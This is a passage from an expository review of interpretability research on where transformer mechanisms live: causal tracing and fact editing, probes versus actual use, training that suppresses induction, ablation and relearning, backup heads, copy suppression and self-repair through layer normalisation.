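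They located facts with causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, but adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noised prompt again, replaces the activations at one place with those from the clean run, and sees how much of the probability comes back:

tracing effect = p(correct answer, noised subject, activations restored) − p(correct answer, noised subject)

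A large effect means the restored activations carry information about the fact. Hase and colleagues usually restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The tracing effect is how much restoring a layer's original activations recovers the correct answer after noise is added to the input. For each fact, the study also used ROME, which changes one matrix in one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If edits work best where a fact is stored, success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8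 per cent.

Those figures probably make tracing look worse than it is. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for anything other than the choice of layer to explain. When they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, but tracing still added no more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with an artificial goal that copied the set-up of tracing itself, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt.

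Their explanation resembles the argument from task loss: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. The study covered short English prompts and two modest-sized models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Boglioni and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning.

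Overriding a fact is a weaker result than removing it, and this difference is central to a later reply to Hase and colleagues. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They argued that it finds the components that turn a stored fact into an answer, and that researchers should instead edit the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they identified those layers by finding where trained probes could suddenly read the sport. They then fine-tuned the model to give a false answer, changing about the same number of weights in each location.

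To test whether the true answers were still in the model, the researchers retrained it on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The facts were independent, so the model could answer correctly about the second half only by chance or because the old facts had survived. Models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited at the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

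The retraining result comes from a single task. On the other tasks, the models relearned the answers too easily or hardly at all, whichever weights Guo and colleagues had edited. Still, the result largely reconciles the two studies. Hase and colleagues measured changes in the output, which an edit almost anywhere in the model can produce, but the edit's location can affect how much of the old knowledge remains.

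### A planted concept and the difference between readable and used

A 2026 experiment tried to install a chosen concept in a small network that played Domineering, a board game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. The researcher divided the 16 by 16 board into 16 sectors and trained the network both to play the game and to report the concept, which was how many more vertical than horizontal moves were available in each sector.

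The researcher then copied the small network into the first three layers of a larger one. The larger network's extra heads and neurons in those layers started with output weights of zero, so the copied circuits initially worked exactly as before. From then on, the larger network trained only on the game, and its loss had no term for the sector balance.

After training, a linear probe at layer 2, the last copied layer, explained about 33 per cent of the variance in the sector balance, compared with about 28 per cent in large networks that had started from random weights. The probe did worse than this in a third group, which contained a copy of a small network that had never learned the sector balance. Copying in just any trained network therefore doesn't explain the gain.

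The gap was also shrinking throughout training. Two curves fitted the data reasonably well, one in which the gap eventually vanished and one in which it persisted, and three random seeds per group were too few for the researcher to tell which was right. The researcher guessed that a gap of a little over 4 percentage points would remain. Even if it did, the small network had lost most of what had been planted in it. It had been trained to report the sector balance, and a probe could now recover only a third of the balance's variance.

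Even a large and lasting gap would not have shown that the network used the planted concept. A probe shows that an outside predictor can extract information from the activations, but the network uses that information only if later components read it and the output depends on it. If a head wrote the sector balance into the residual stream along a direction that no later component reads, a probe could recover it perfectly, but the planted mechanism would have no effect on the output.

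Conversely, a network may depend on information stored in a form that a linear probe can't extract, so a mechanism can work even when the probe scores low. To test whether the Domineering network used the sector balance represented at layer 2, the researcher could have changed the activations there to represent a different balance and checked whether the choice of move changed accordingly. But the researcher only wanted to find out whether the representation survived, since a planted circuit would be little help in interpreting the network if it didn't.

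A study of truthfulness shows most clearly how much the components where information is readable can differ from those where the model uses it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from an earlier result on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Probes distinguished true from false answers especially well in certain heads, and adding a fixed vector to the outputs of the best 16 made the model more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the model handled truthfulness in the heads where it was most readable.

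Wang and Veitch suspected that the fixed vectors were poor edits for the other heads. So they trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers, and allowed each edit to act only through a chosen set of heads. The 16 random heads now often did as well as the 16 selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched that fine-tuning, and probes had not scored highly on any of the five.

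Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to where an edit could control the model's answers, though the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes. Only the chosen heads could change, so training could reduce the loss only through them. Ordinary task training does not require the loss to be reduced through an installed mechanism.

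The same distinction affects how much the removal experiments can show. Jain and colleagues used probes, but the pruned models also counted *a* correctly, which shows that the old count could still drive the output. Guo and colleagues used probes both to choose the lookup layers and to check the edited models, so that check partly favours their own method. Their retraining test doesn't have this problem.

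### Changing what the loss rewards

All the experiments so far tried to change a mechanism but left the network free to get its outputs right in another way. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) instead changed which outputs count toward the loss. Its method, HAPAX, trains a language model from scratch and leaves out of the loss every position that an induction head could predict. For example, if the token pair A B occurs a second time in the text, the loss excludes the model's prediction of the second B.

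This removes the reward for induction and also penalizes it. Suppose the text contains A B and later another A. If B follows again, the position is excluded from the loss. If the next token hasn't followed A before, the position counts, and a model that copied B is wrong. Induction therefore predicts the wrong token at every position that counts, so training pushes against copying wherever it happens, and no head can lower the loss by taking over induction.

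Şahin and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX dropped 31.7 per cent. To check whether the reduced training signal explained the HAPAX model's weaker repetition, they trained another model for 5,000 steps, dropping the same number of positions at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy, the randomly masked model with 93.5 per cent and the HAPAX model with 13.3 per cent.

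The table compares the ordinary and HAPAX models at the end of training. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the token it should copy. In-context tasks are ones the model must infer from five examples in its prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after examples like "Greece: Athens".

| Measure | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80% (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
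| Accuracy on 34 in-context tasks that need more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three of those tasks that classify or answer questions about passages | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Picking the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |

The HAPAX model had fewer and weaker induction heads than the ordinary model, and their number did not jump suddenly early in training. Most abilities that depend on copying were much worse. The other in-context abilities were preserved on average and emerged at about the same time as in the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt didn't contain the answer, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly. Part of the ordinary model's score had evidently come from copying answers out of the prompt, which also explains its large lead on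 the passage tasks. Its accuracy on those tasks fell to 4.7 per cent when the examples didn't contain the answer, against 18.1 per cent for HAPAX.

These scores are low for both models, and HAPAX also did worse on ordinary text, with a loss of 3.76 at step 5,000 compared with 2.67 for normal training. A stricter version, which also dropped positions where the repeated tokens were only similar, halved the average score on the 34 tasks to 10.9 per cent. The main results come from one random seed, though two further runs and a model of 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

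Even HAPAX did not remove every part of the induction mechanism. Some heads still attended to the token that an induction head would copy, but of the ten that did so most strongly, six made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Training had left the matching step in place but changed what the heads wrote after finding a match. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns would have overestimated how much copying remained.

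Some of this matching may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into the untrained version of that model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most ended training among the ordinary model's strongest matching heads, and two were among the top three in the HAPAX model, which had the same starting weights. This fits the toy model, in which small initial differences determine which path performs the task.

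HAPAX prevented copying from developing, which may be easier than removing it from a trained model. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated induction heads in models that had already learned to copy. The models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The researchers attribute this to a second set of heads, which copy whole words or phrases by meaning and work in parallel with the first. Such heads also developed under HAPAX.

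## The case that ablation during training moves a mechanism to another head

Feucht and colleagues didn't train their models further after ablating the induction heads, so the models could already do the paraphrasing that remained. Further training could also change what other heads do. If a working head stays off during training, the loss rises and that head can't bring it back down, but another head may learn the same computation. The new head learns it from the training data, and nothing is copied from the old head.

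To show that ablation during training moves a mechanism to another head, a researcher would take a trained model, ablate the head that implements the mechanism, and measure how well every other head can perform the same function. Training would then continue with the original head still ablated. If a head that couldn't perform the function before this further training can perform it afterward, the mechanism has moved.

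No published study seems to have ablated a trained attention head, kept it ablated during further training, and shown its mechanism moving to another head. Measuring the heads only at the end of training isn't enough. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint. It doesn't show how the head acquired its function. Some existing experiments start from random weights, so there is no mechanism to move. Others remove neurons instead of heads, or damage a head but let it relearn.

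### Any head in the layer can learn the job

The closest evidence for attention heads comes from Singh and colleagues, who ablated heads both after training and throughout it. When they ablated Head 3 in the trained two-layer network, the other second-layer heads almost made up for its loss.

They also switched on the second-layer heads one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the loss fell with each addition. The same happened when they left out Head 3 and began with Head 1. If a researcher ablated Head 3 and resumed training, the head that replaced it would be one of seven that already partly perform the same mechanism. This network is therefore a poor place to observe relocation, because so much of the mechanism is already in other heads.

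Working alone, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. The other heads did not specialise in those sequences. They generally did worse on them than their own average, probably because the sequences were hard. The copying step showed some sign of specialisation. When Singh and colleagues gave every head perfect attention, so that only copying errors remained, Head 3's few mistakes were mainly on two of the five labels, which Heads 1 and 5 copied almost perfectly. The researchers consider the evidence for such a division of labour mixed.

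The runs from scratch show more clearly what a single head can learn. Early in training, the full network plateaued at about 50 per cent accuracy. It had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Its accuracy then jumped as the induction heads formed. The eight networks with only one active second-layer head all learned the task too. They reached the same plateau, but their accuracy jumped later than the full network's, at a time that depended on the head. When the researchers trained Head 3 with any one other head, the loss curve came close to that of the full network, so most of the full network's extra speed came from having any second head.

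So every head in that layer can implement the mechanism, at least if it starts from random weights. A head in a trained network starts from weights that already do something else, which could help or hinder it in learning the mechanism.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fixed the attention of one second-layer head from the start of training and trained the other seven. In one run, the fixed head always split its attention equally between the two labels, so it carried no information about which was correct. The network learned the task without it, using the other heads, after the usual plateau. This is the study's closest example of training around a disabled head, but here too the head had never worked.

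In another run, the fixed head always attended to the wrong label. The loss fell smoothly, with no plateau, because the network learned to use this head by copying both labels from the sequence and subtracting the wrong one.

If ablation during training replaces a head's output with a constant, the rest of the network can learn nothing about the input from that output. A head that is reliably wrong still provides information about the input, so training may build a new mechanism around it instead of in another head.

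### Concepts relearned after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, started from trained models but removed neurons rather than heads. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to find names in text and classify them as people, places, organisations and so on. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to location names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task.

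The table gives the F1 scores for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of names it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and pruned neurons | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for location | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for location | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
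| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained most of it within two epochs, or about 3,700 updates at the study's batch size. In one run, its score on location names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then returned to 0.941 after two epochs. Pruning the neurons for person names gave a similar result.

After retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again to find out which had taken over. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer, layer 6, had the largest share of the neurons in the top half of the ranking, at 22 per cent. Afterwards, layer 4 had the largest share, at 20 per cent, and layer 6's share had fallen to 9 per cent. In DistilGPT2 the largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 the location neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers. Lo and colleagues concluded that the models had relocated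 the concept to earlier layers.

Some of this shift was probably unavoidable. The ranking compares neurons with one another, so its top half always contains half the neurons, regardless of what they do. Pruning that half removed about three quarters of the neurons in DistilBERT's layer 6, but slightly under half of those in layer 4. With so little of layer 6 left, the new top half had to include more neurons from other layers. The highest-ranked neurons in the retrained model were still in the later layers.

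Neurons that came to respond to location names had often responded to something related before. One in layer 5 of DistilBERT had responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs of retraining, its strongest responses included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch, "Bronze" was back among its top five, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Another neuron switched from responding to surnames such as Wilcox and Navarro to responding to places such as Congo and Delhi. Lo and colleagues suggest that these earlier responses prime a neuron for its new role.

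They measured the similarity between a neuron's old and new responses on a scale from −1 to 1, and warn that its relationship to relearning isn't clear. The experiment on person names gives another reason for caution, because layers 5 and 6 responded most strongly to person names after retraining, but their average similarity was only 0.11 and 0.04, respectively. If priming mattered a great deal, these averages should have been higher, although many individual neurons scored high on both measures.

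A more serious limitation is that Lo and colleagues identified the new neurons by their activity and did not ablate them. A neuron can respond to place names without contributing to the model's answers. The DistilGPT2 results suggest that this is a real problem, because pruning random neurons did far more damage than pruning the neurons that ranked highest for location. Recovery was also slower after random pruning, which Lo and colleagues take as evidence that removing a concept triggers a distinctive kind of adaptation. A simpler explanation is that the ranking missed many of the neurons that the task depended on most.

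They also don't mention holding the pruned weights at zero during retraining, so it's unclear whether the old neurons were blocked throughout, as they would be under ablation. DistilGPT2 may have ended with a higher score than it started with just because of the extra training, since the original model had been fine-tuned for only three epochs.

Still, DistilBERT's fall and recovery are hard to explain without some substantial reorganisation. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the surviving neurons could learn the task again from examples. That counts as relocation if those neurons couldn't do the task before, but the study doesn't establish this for any particular neuron.

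Later work on editing and unlearning has shown that behaviours return, but gives weaker evidence of where in the model they are then produced. Refusals returned in the models of Glass and colleagues, possibly through a new route or one that had survived. The untrained facts that came back in the experiment by Guo and colleagues had survived the edit, so their return isn't evidence of relocation.

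### Training with some heads off

Two training methods disable attention heads on purpose, though neither aims to move a function to a new head. *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) proposes HeadMask to keep a few heads from dominating a translation model. One version masks randomly chosen heads in each batch. The other first runs the batch without updating any weights to find the most important heads, then masks those heads and updates the model using the rest.

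Masking the most important heads is close to ablating a working mechanism during training, but the set of masked heads changes. Once another head becomes one of the most important, HeadMask starts masking it too. This should spread the work more evenly across heads. A test of relocation would instead keep the same head ablated until another head has developed the mechanism.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) used random masking on already trained chat models, whose refusal of harmful requests depended heavily on a small number of heads. The researchers fine-tuned four models on a mix of refusal examples, for which they dropped each head with probability 0.5, and ordinary requests, for which they left all the heads on. Afterwards, refusal declined much more gradually as they ablated more heads.

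Other heads evidently became more useful for refusal, but the original heads kept their role. Each original head was left unablated for about half of the refusal training and could keep learning. The toy model produces the same duplication when ablation has no particular target. The comparison was also with the models before fine-tuning, so the additional refusal training may account for part of the change.

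### Circuits that return to their original heads

When the original heads can still be trained, a damaged mechanism tends to return in those same heads. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) showed this in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the circuit by fine-tuning the model on 6,360 sentences that ended with the wrong name, then retrained the model on correct sentences.

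For a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", one set of corrupted data ended with "Mark" instead of "Rebecca". The logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name was 3.55 in the original model and −11.06 after five epochs of training on corrupted data. The name-mover heads now copied the repeated name, and the heads that normally suppress the correct name now suppressed the repeated one.

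In another corrupted dataset, the examples ended with an unrelated name, such as "Stephanie". After training on this data, the name movers stopped copying the correct name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to an earlier group, the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name but now steered them away from both names. With both datasets, most of the damage was in heads that already belonged to the circuit.

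Retraining on correct sentences restored the behaviour in a few epochs, and the original heads largely resumed their roles. For example, head 9 in layer 9, one of the main name movers, again attended to the correct name and copied it, more strongly than before the corruption. The recovered circuits also included some heads that the original circuit did not.

The researchers found much the same with a different behaviour. Given a sentence that says a war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17.., GPT-2 small assigns more probability to later years than to earlier ones. They trained it on earlier years instead. After three epochs, the total probability of later years minus that of earlier years was −97 per cent, and most of the attention heads had dropped out of the circuit the researchers could recover. After three epochs of correct data, the difference was 94 per cent, and heads that had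 dropped out, including head 1 in layer 9, were in the circuit again.

That head's return is more surprising than the name mover's, because the head had apparently stopped contributing to the circuit. But a head can drop out of a circuit with little change to its own weights if later components stop using its output. The MLPs had switched from favoring later years to favoring earlier ones. When they switched back, the old heads may have become useful again with little change.

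None of this shows that a mechanism would stay in its old head under ablation. A corrupted head still contributes to the output, so the loss still produces a gradient for its weights. It also has much less to learn than a head new to the task. The name mover that copied "Mark" could already attend to a name and copy it, and only had to choose the other name. The corruption was also fairly light, at roughly 3,200 small updates for the repeated-name data, and undoing it is probably easier than building a new name mover.

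An ablated head gets no such gradient, so training can't make use of it even if it already does what the task needs. The results from Chhabra and colleagues therefore apply more to heads that return to use, or that are ablated for only some training steps, than to heads that are ablated permanently.

They also fine-tuned the model without damaging anything, which provides a baseline. This recruited some new heads, but most of the improvement came from the original circuit. After three epochs on correct sentences, the difference between the two logits had grown to about 11.5, of which components outside the original circuit accounted for 2.2. After 100 epochs, the difference was 26.7, and such components accounted for only 0.4.

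Mechanisms can also change during ordinary training with little sign in behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed ten training runs of a language model as it learned grammatical agreement. In one run, the neurons behind this ability became less concentrated partway through training and then concentrated again, but the model did not get worse at agreement. So if a mechanism appears in a new head while another head is ablated, a comparison run without ablation is still needed to show that the ablation caused it.

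### What should decide the new host

If ablation does move a mechanism, it most likely moves it to a head that already does part of the job. In the toy model, if the old path is off and two others start at 0.05 and 0.01, they end at 0.83 and 0.17 under gradient flow. If each step uses only the sign of the gradient, they end at 0.59 and 0.41. The optimiser may therefore determine whether the mechanism moves mainly to one head or is split between two.

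The best example of training promoting a backup head comes from the indirect-object circuit. Head 10 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is a known backup for the main name movers, and in the intact model it adds only about 0.4 to the relevant logit. After Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model normally for three epochs, the head added 1.8 and behaved like a regular name mover. They didn't ablate the main name movers during training. Doing so would presumably have increased the pressure on the backup to grow, but the backup would also have contributed more from the first step, leaving less for training to add.

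Small starting advantages also matter among heads with no established role, as they do in the theoretical model of Nguyen and colleagues. Singh and colleagues compared 40 heads from five networks with different random starts. Heads that learned faster on their own tended to become stronger induction heads in the full network, though the relationship was loose.

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find which heads in a trained model are likely to take over a mechanism, because a head with an unused ability has little effect on the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this with eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time. When they instead removed the three main name movers and ranked heads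 by how much each one's importance grew, the figure rose to 94 per cent. A ranking like this, made before training continues, would give a researcher a list of candidates and a record of what they could already do.

The head that takes over the mechanism must also come after the heads whose output it uses and before the components that use its own output. More than one layer can meet this requirement. Across the ten runs in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the dominant heads for agreement at the end of training were always in the last eight of the model's 24 layers, but not always in the same layer.

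A head must be in the right layer and must also read the directions in which earlier heads write. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three networks from different random weights and keeping the trained first layer of each. They paired each first layer with a new second layer, which always started from the same random weights, and trained only the second layer. All three first layers supplied the information an induction head needs, but the second layer learned far faster with the one from the network whose own second layer had started from those same weights. The other two first layers wrote the same kind of information in directions that the new heads' starting weights were less suited to reading.

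In their main network, Head 1 seems the most likely to take over from Head 3, judging by the wiring. All three previous-token heads fed Head 3, two of them also fed Head 1, and one fed Head 2. However, Head 1 was slow to learn when trained alone, and nobody has tried the experiment.

The successor would need more than the previous-token heads, because the other five first-layer heads also affected what the induction heads copied. When Singh and colleagues ablated those five but kept the second layer's attention patterns unchanged, accuracy fell to 34 per cent. A head could therefore learn to attend to the right label and still fail to copy it because it lacks the connections for that step.

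Free capacity is the condition with the least evidence. A head that already does something useful can't change its output freely, because the loss rises wherever its old function suffers. The mechanism might therefore move to a less capable head that has no other function. Lo and colleagues found that some neurons took on location names and kept or regained part of their earlier role, which suggests that the new component doesn't have to be unused, though nobody measured how much spare capacity those neurons had.

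Each head in the network of Singh and colleagues had only eight dimensions, and any one of them could learn the whole task. But the task had only five labels, and the copying step took longer to learn when the researchers added more. An induction head in a language model has to copy any of tens of thousands of tokens, so a head that already has another function may not have the capacity to copy them all. Several heads might then each take over part of the copying. Ablating them one at a time afterwards could show little effect, and a researcher looking for a single successor would miss that the mechanism had moved.

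## The case that the replacement was already there

A head that seems to have taken over a mechanism during further training may already have been a backup that became active in the first forward pass after the ablation. It is also possible that nothing replaced the ablated component. Another component may have stopped counteracting it, or the ablation may not have removed what the researcher thought it did.

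### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. When they knocked out the name-mover heads, other heads that don't normally copy the correct name began to copy it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this shift. The table shows how much each group of heads directly adds to the correct name's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the repeated name.

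| Direct contribution to the lead | Intact model | Three main name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Actual lead in the output | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Ablation removed 2.52, but the lead fell by only 0.28. The backups made up 1.11 of the loss and the other 133 heads made up 1.17, so the documented backups account for only about half of the recovery. The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the lead because other parts of the model contribute too.

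McGrath and colleagues saw a similar response in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost.

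For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, though on average the rest of the model compensated only partially. The model was trained without dropout, so these backup components, like the redundant induction heads that Singh and colleagues found, developed without any pressure from ablation.

### Heads that stop opposing

GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these "negative" heads help the model hedge, since confident mistakes are costly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the strongest of them does on ordinary text. It is head 7 in layer 10, or L10H7, and it takes part in a process with three steps:

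1. Earlier components predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour a second "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the first "love", because its query matches whichever token the model is currently predicting.
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To test this description, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except the last two steps. Those two steps preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They also examined the weights directly and found that 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten that L10H7 suppresses most when it attends to them.

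Copy suppression produces self-repair as a side effect. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and pushes its logit down. When the name movers are turned off, there is much less of a prediction to suppress, so L10H7 pushes the logit down less. The logit therefore falls by less than the name movers had been adding. L10H7's contribution rises because its suppression weakens, not because it has started to copy the name.

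McDougall and colleagues calculated each later component's share of the repair as

share = (its contribution after ablation − its contribution before) / (the same difference summed over all later components)

L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, together accounted for 39 per cent. They explain much of the repair that came from outside the documented backups, though the figure comes from a separate experiment and doesn't correspond exactly to the table above.

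The name movers' output normally makes negative heads attend more to the predicted name and backup heads attend less. Ablating the name movers removes that output, so the negative heads attend to the name less and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it more. Both changes raise the correct name's lead, and both come from fixed weights responding to a different input.

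It is only partly clear what restrains the backup heads. Most of them respond little to the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the correct name's logit, so they must be responding to something else in that output. Suppression also has backups. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so ablating L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more.

### Erasure and rescaling on ordinary text

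The evidence so far comes from narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text in seven models, the largest of which was Llama-7B. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the later components more than compensated for the ablated head, and the prediction improved. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all the self-repair, and identified two that contribute.

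They call one of them anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Like L10H7, the neuron counteracts an earlier component. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, no single neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where repair was strongest.

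The other mechanism involves no head or neuron at all. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size. This step is called layer normalisation. If ablation makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains gets larger. With r = S/S′,

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

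Suppose a token has a logit of 10 and a head's direct effect on it is 0.5. If ablating the head gives r = 1.02, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

The stream usually does shrink, probably because the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the other contributions. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most, and the stream shrank on 91 per cent of them under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. They also ablated a head in the model's last layer, where no later component reads its output. Some self-repair still occurred, and only rescaling could have caused it. Under zero ablation, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting it.

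On average across many layers, rescaling made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda calculated this average by counting negative values as 0 and values above 100 per cent as 100. They treat it as a rough indication that the effect exists, and it supports little more than that. They also give 30 per cent as a possible share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

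Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but the rescaling result made them doubt it. They speculate that real backups may exist because each layer improves on the guess it receives. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

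### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A backup of this kind is hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a construction that works like the OR gate described earlier. Let q be 1 while the main head is working and 0 when it is off, and let b be the backup's strength. The output is

q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. Any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model will therefore give the backup the same score as a component that does nothing, even though the output is b when q is 0.

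The method therefore ranks candidate heads by

growth = effect with the main heads off − effect in the intact model

The effect is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities. The researchers scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random documented backup head ranks above a random other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
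|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head with the name movers off | 0.758 |
| Growth when the name movers are removed | 0.941 |
| Growth when equally damaging but wrong heads are removed | about 0.40 |

The last row shows a control for whether any damage of similar size would reveal the same backups. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed performance and changed the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the response depends on which mechanism is missing.

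Freezing the backups shows that they do part of the repair. With the name movers off, the researchers held the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the researchers' own method reduced the lead by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random figure varied a lot. Layer normalisation explains little of the backups' growth. When the researchers fixed the scaling at its original values, the backups kept 81 per cent of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

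Despite the high AUC, the method ranked only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight, and six in its top 20. Wang and colleagues originally found those backups by removing name movers, so some agreement is unsurprising. To address this, the researchers chose another set of five likely backups based on their behavior in the intact model. On this set, growth had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

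Real backups are also easier to spot than the proof suggests, because they are already partly active in the intact model. There, the documented backups attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96. An important step of the mechanism was therefore running before ablation, which strongly supports the view that the replacement was already there. However, a researcher can only use this ranking if they know what the mechanism attends to.

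Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Growth agreed with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, the heads that the method chose to complete an induction circuit did better than random heads, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### Counterweights and the strength of an ablation

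*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that backups mostly just appear to switch on when the main head is ablated. If a later component always responds in proportion to an earlier one, removing the earlier one changes the later one's contribution without switching anything on. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that does switch on, because it only compares the model with and without the earlier component.

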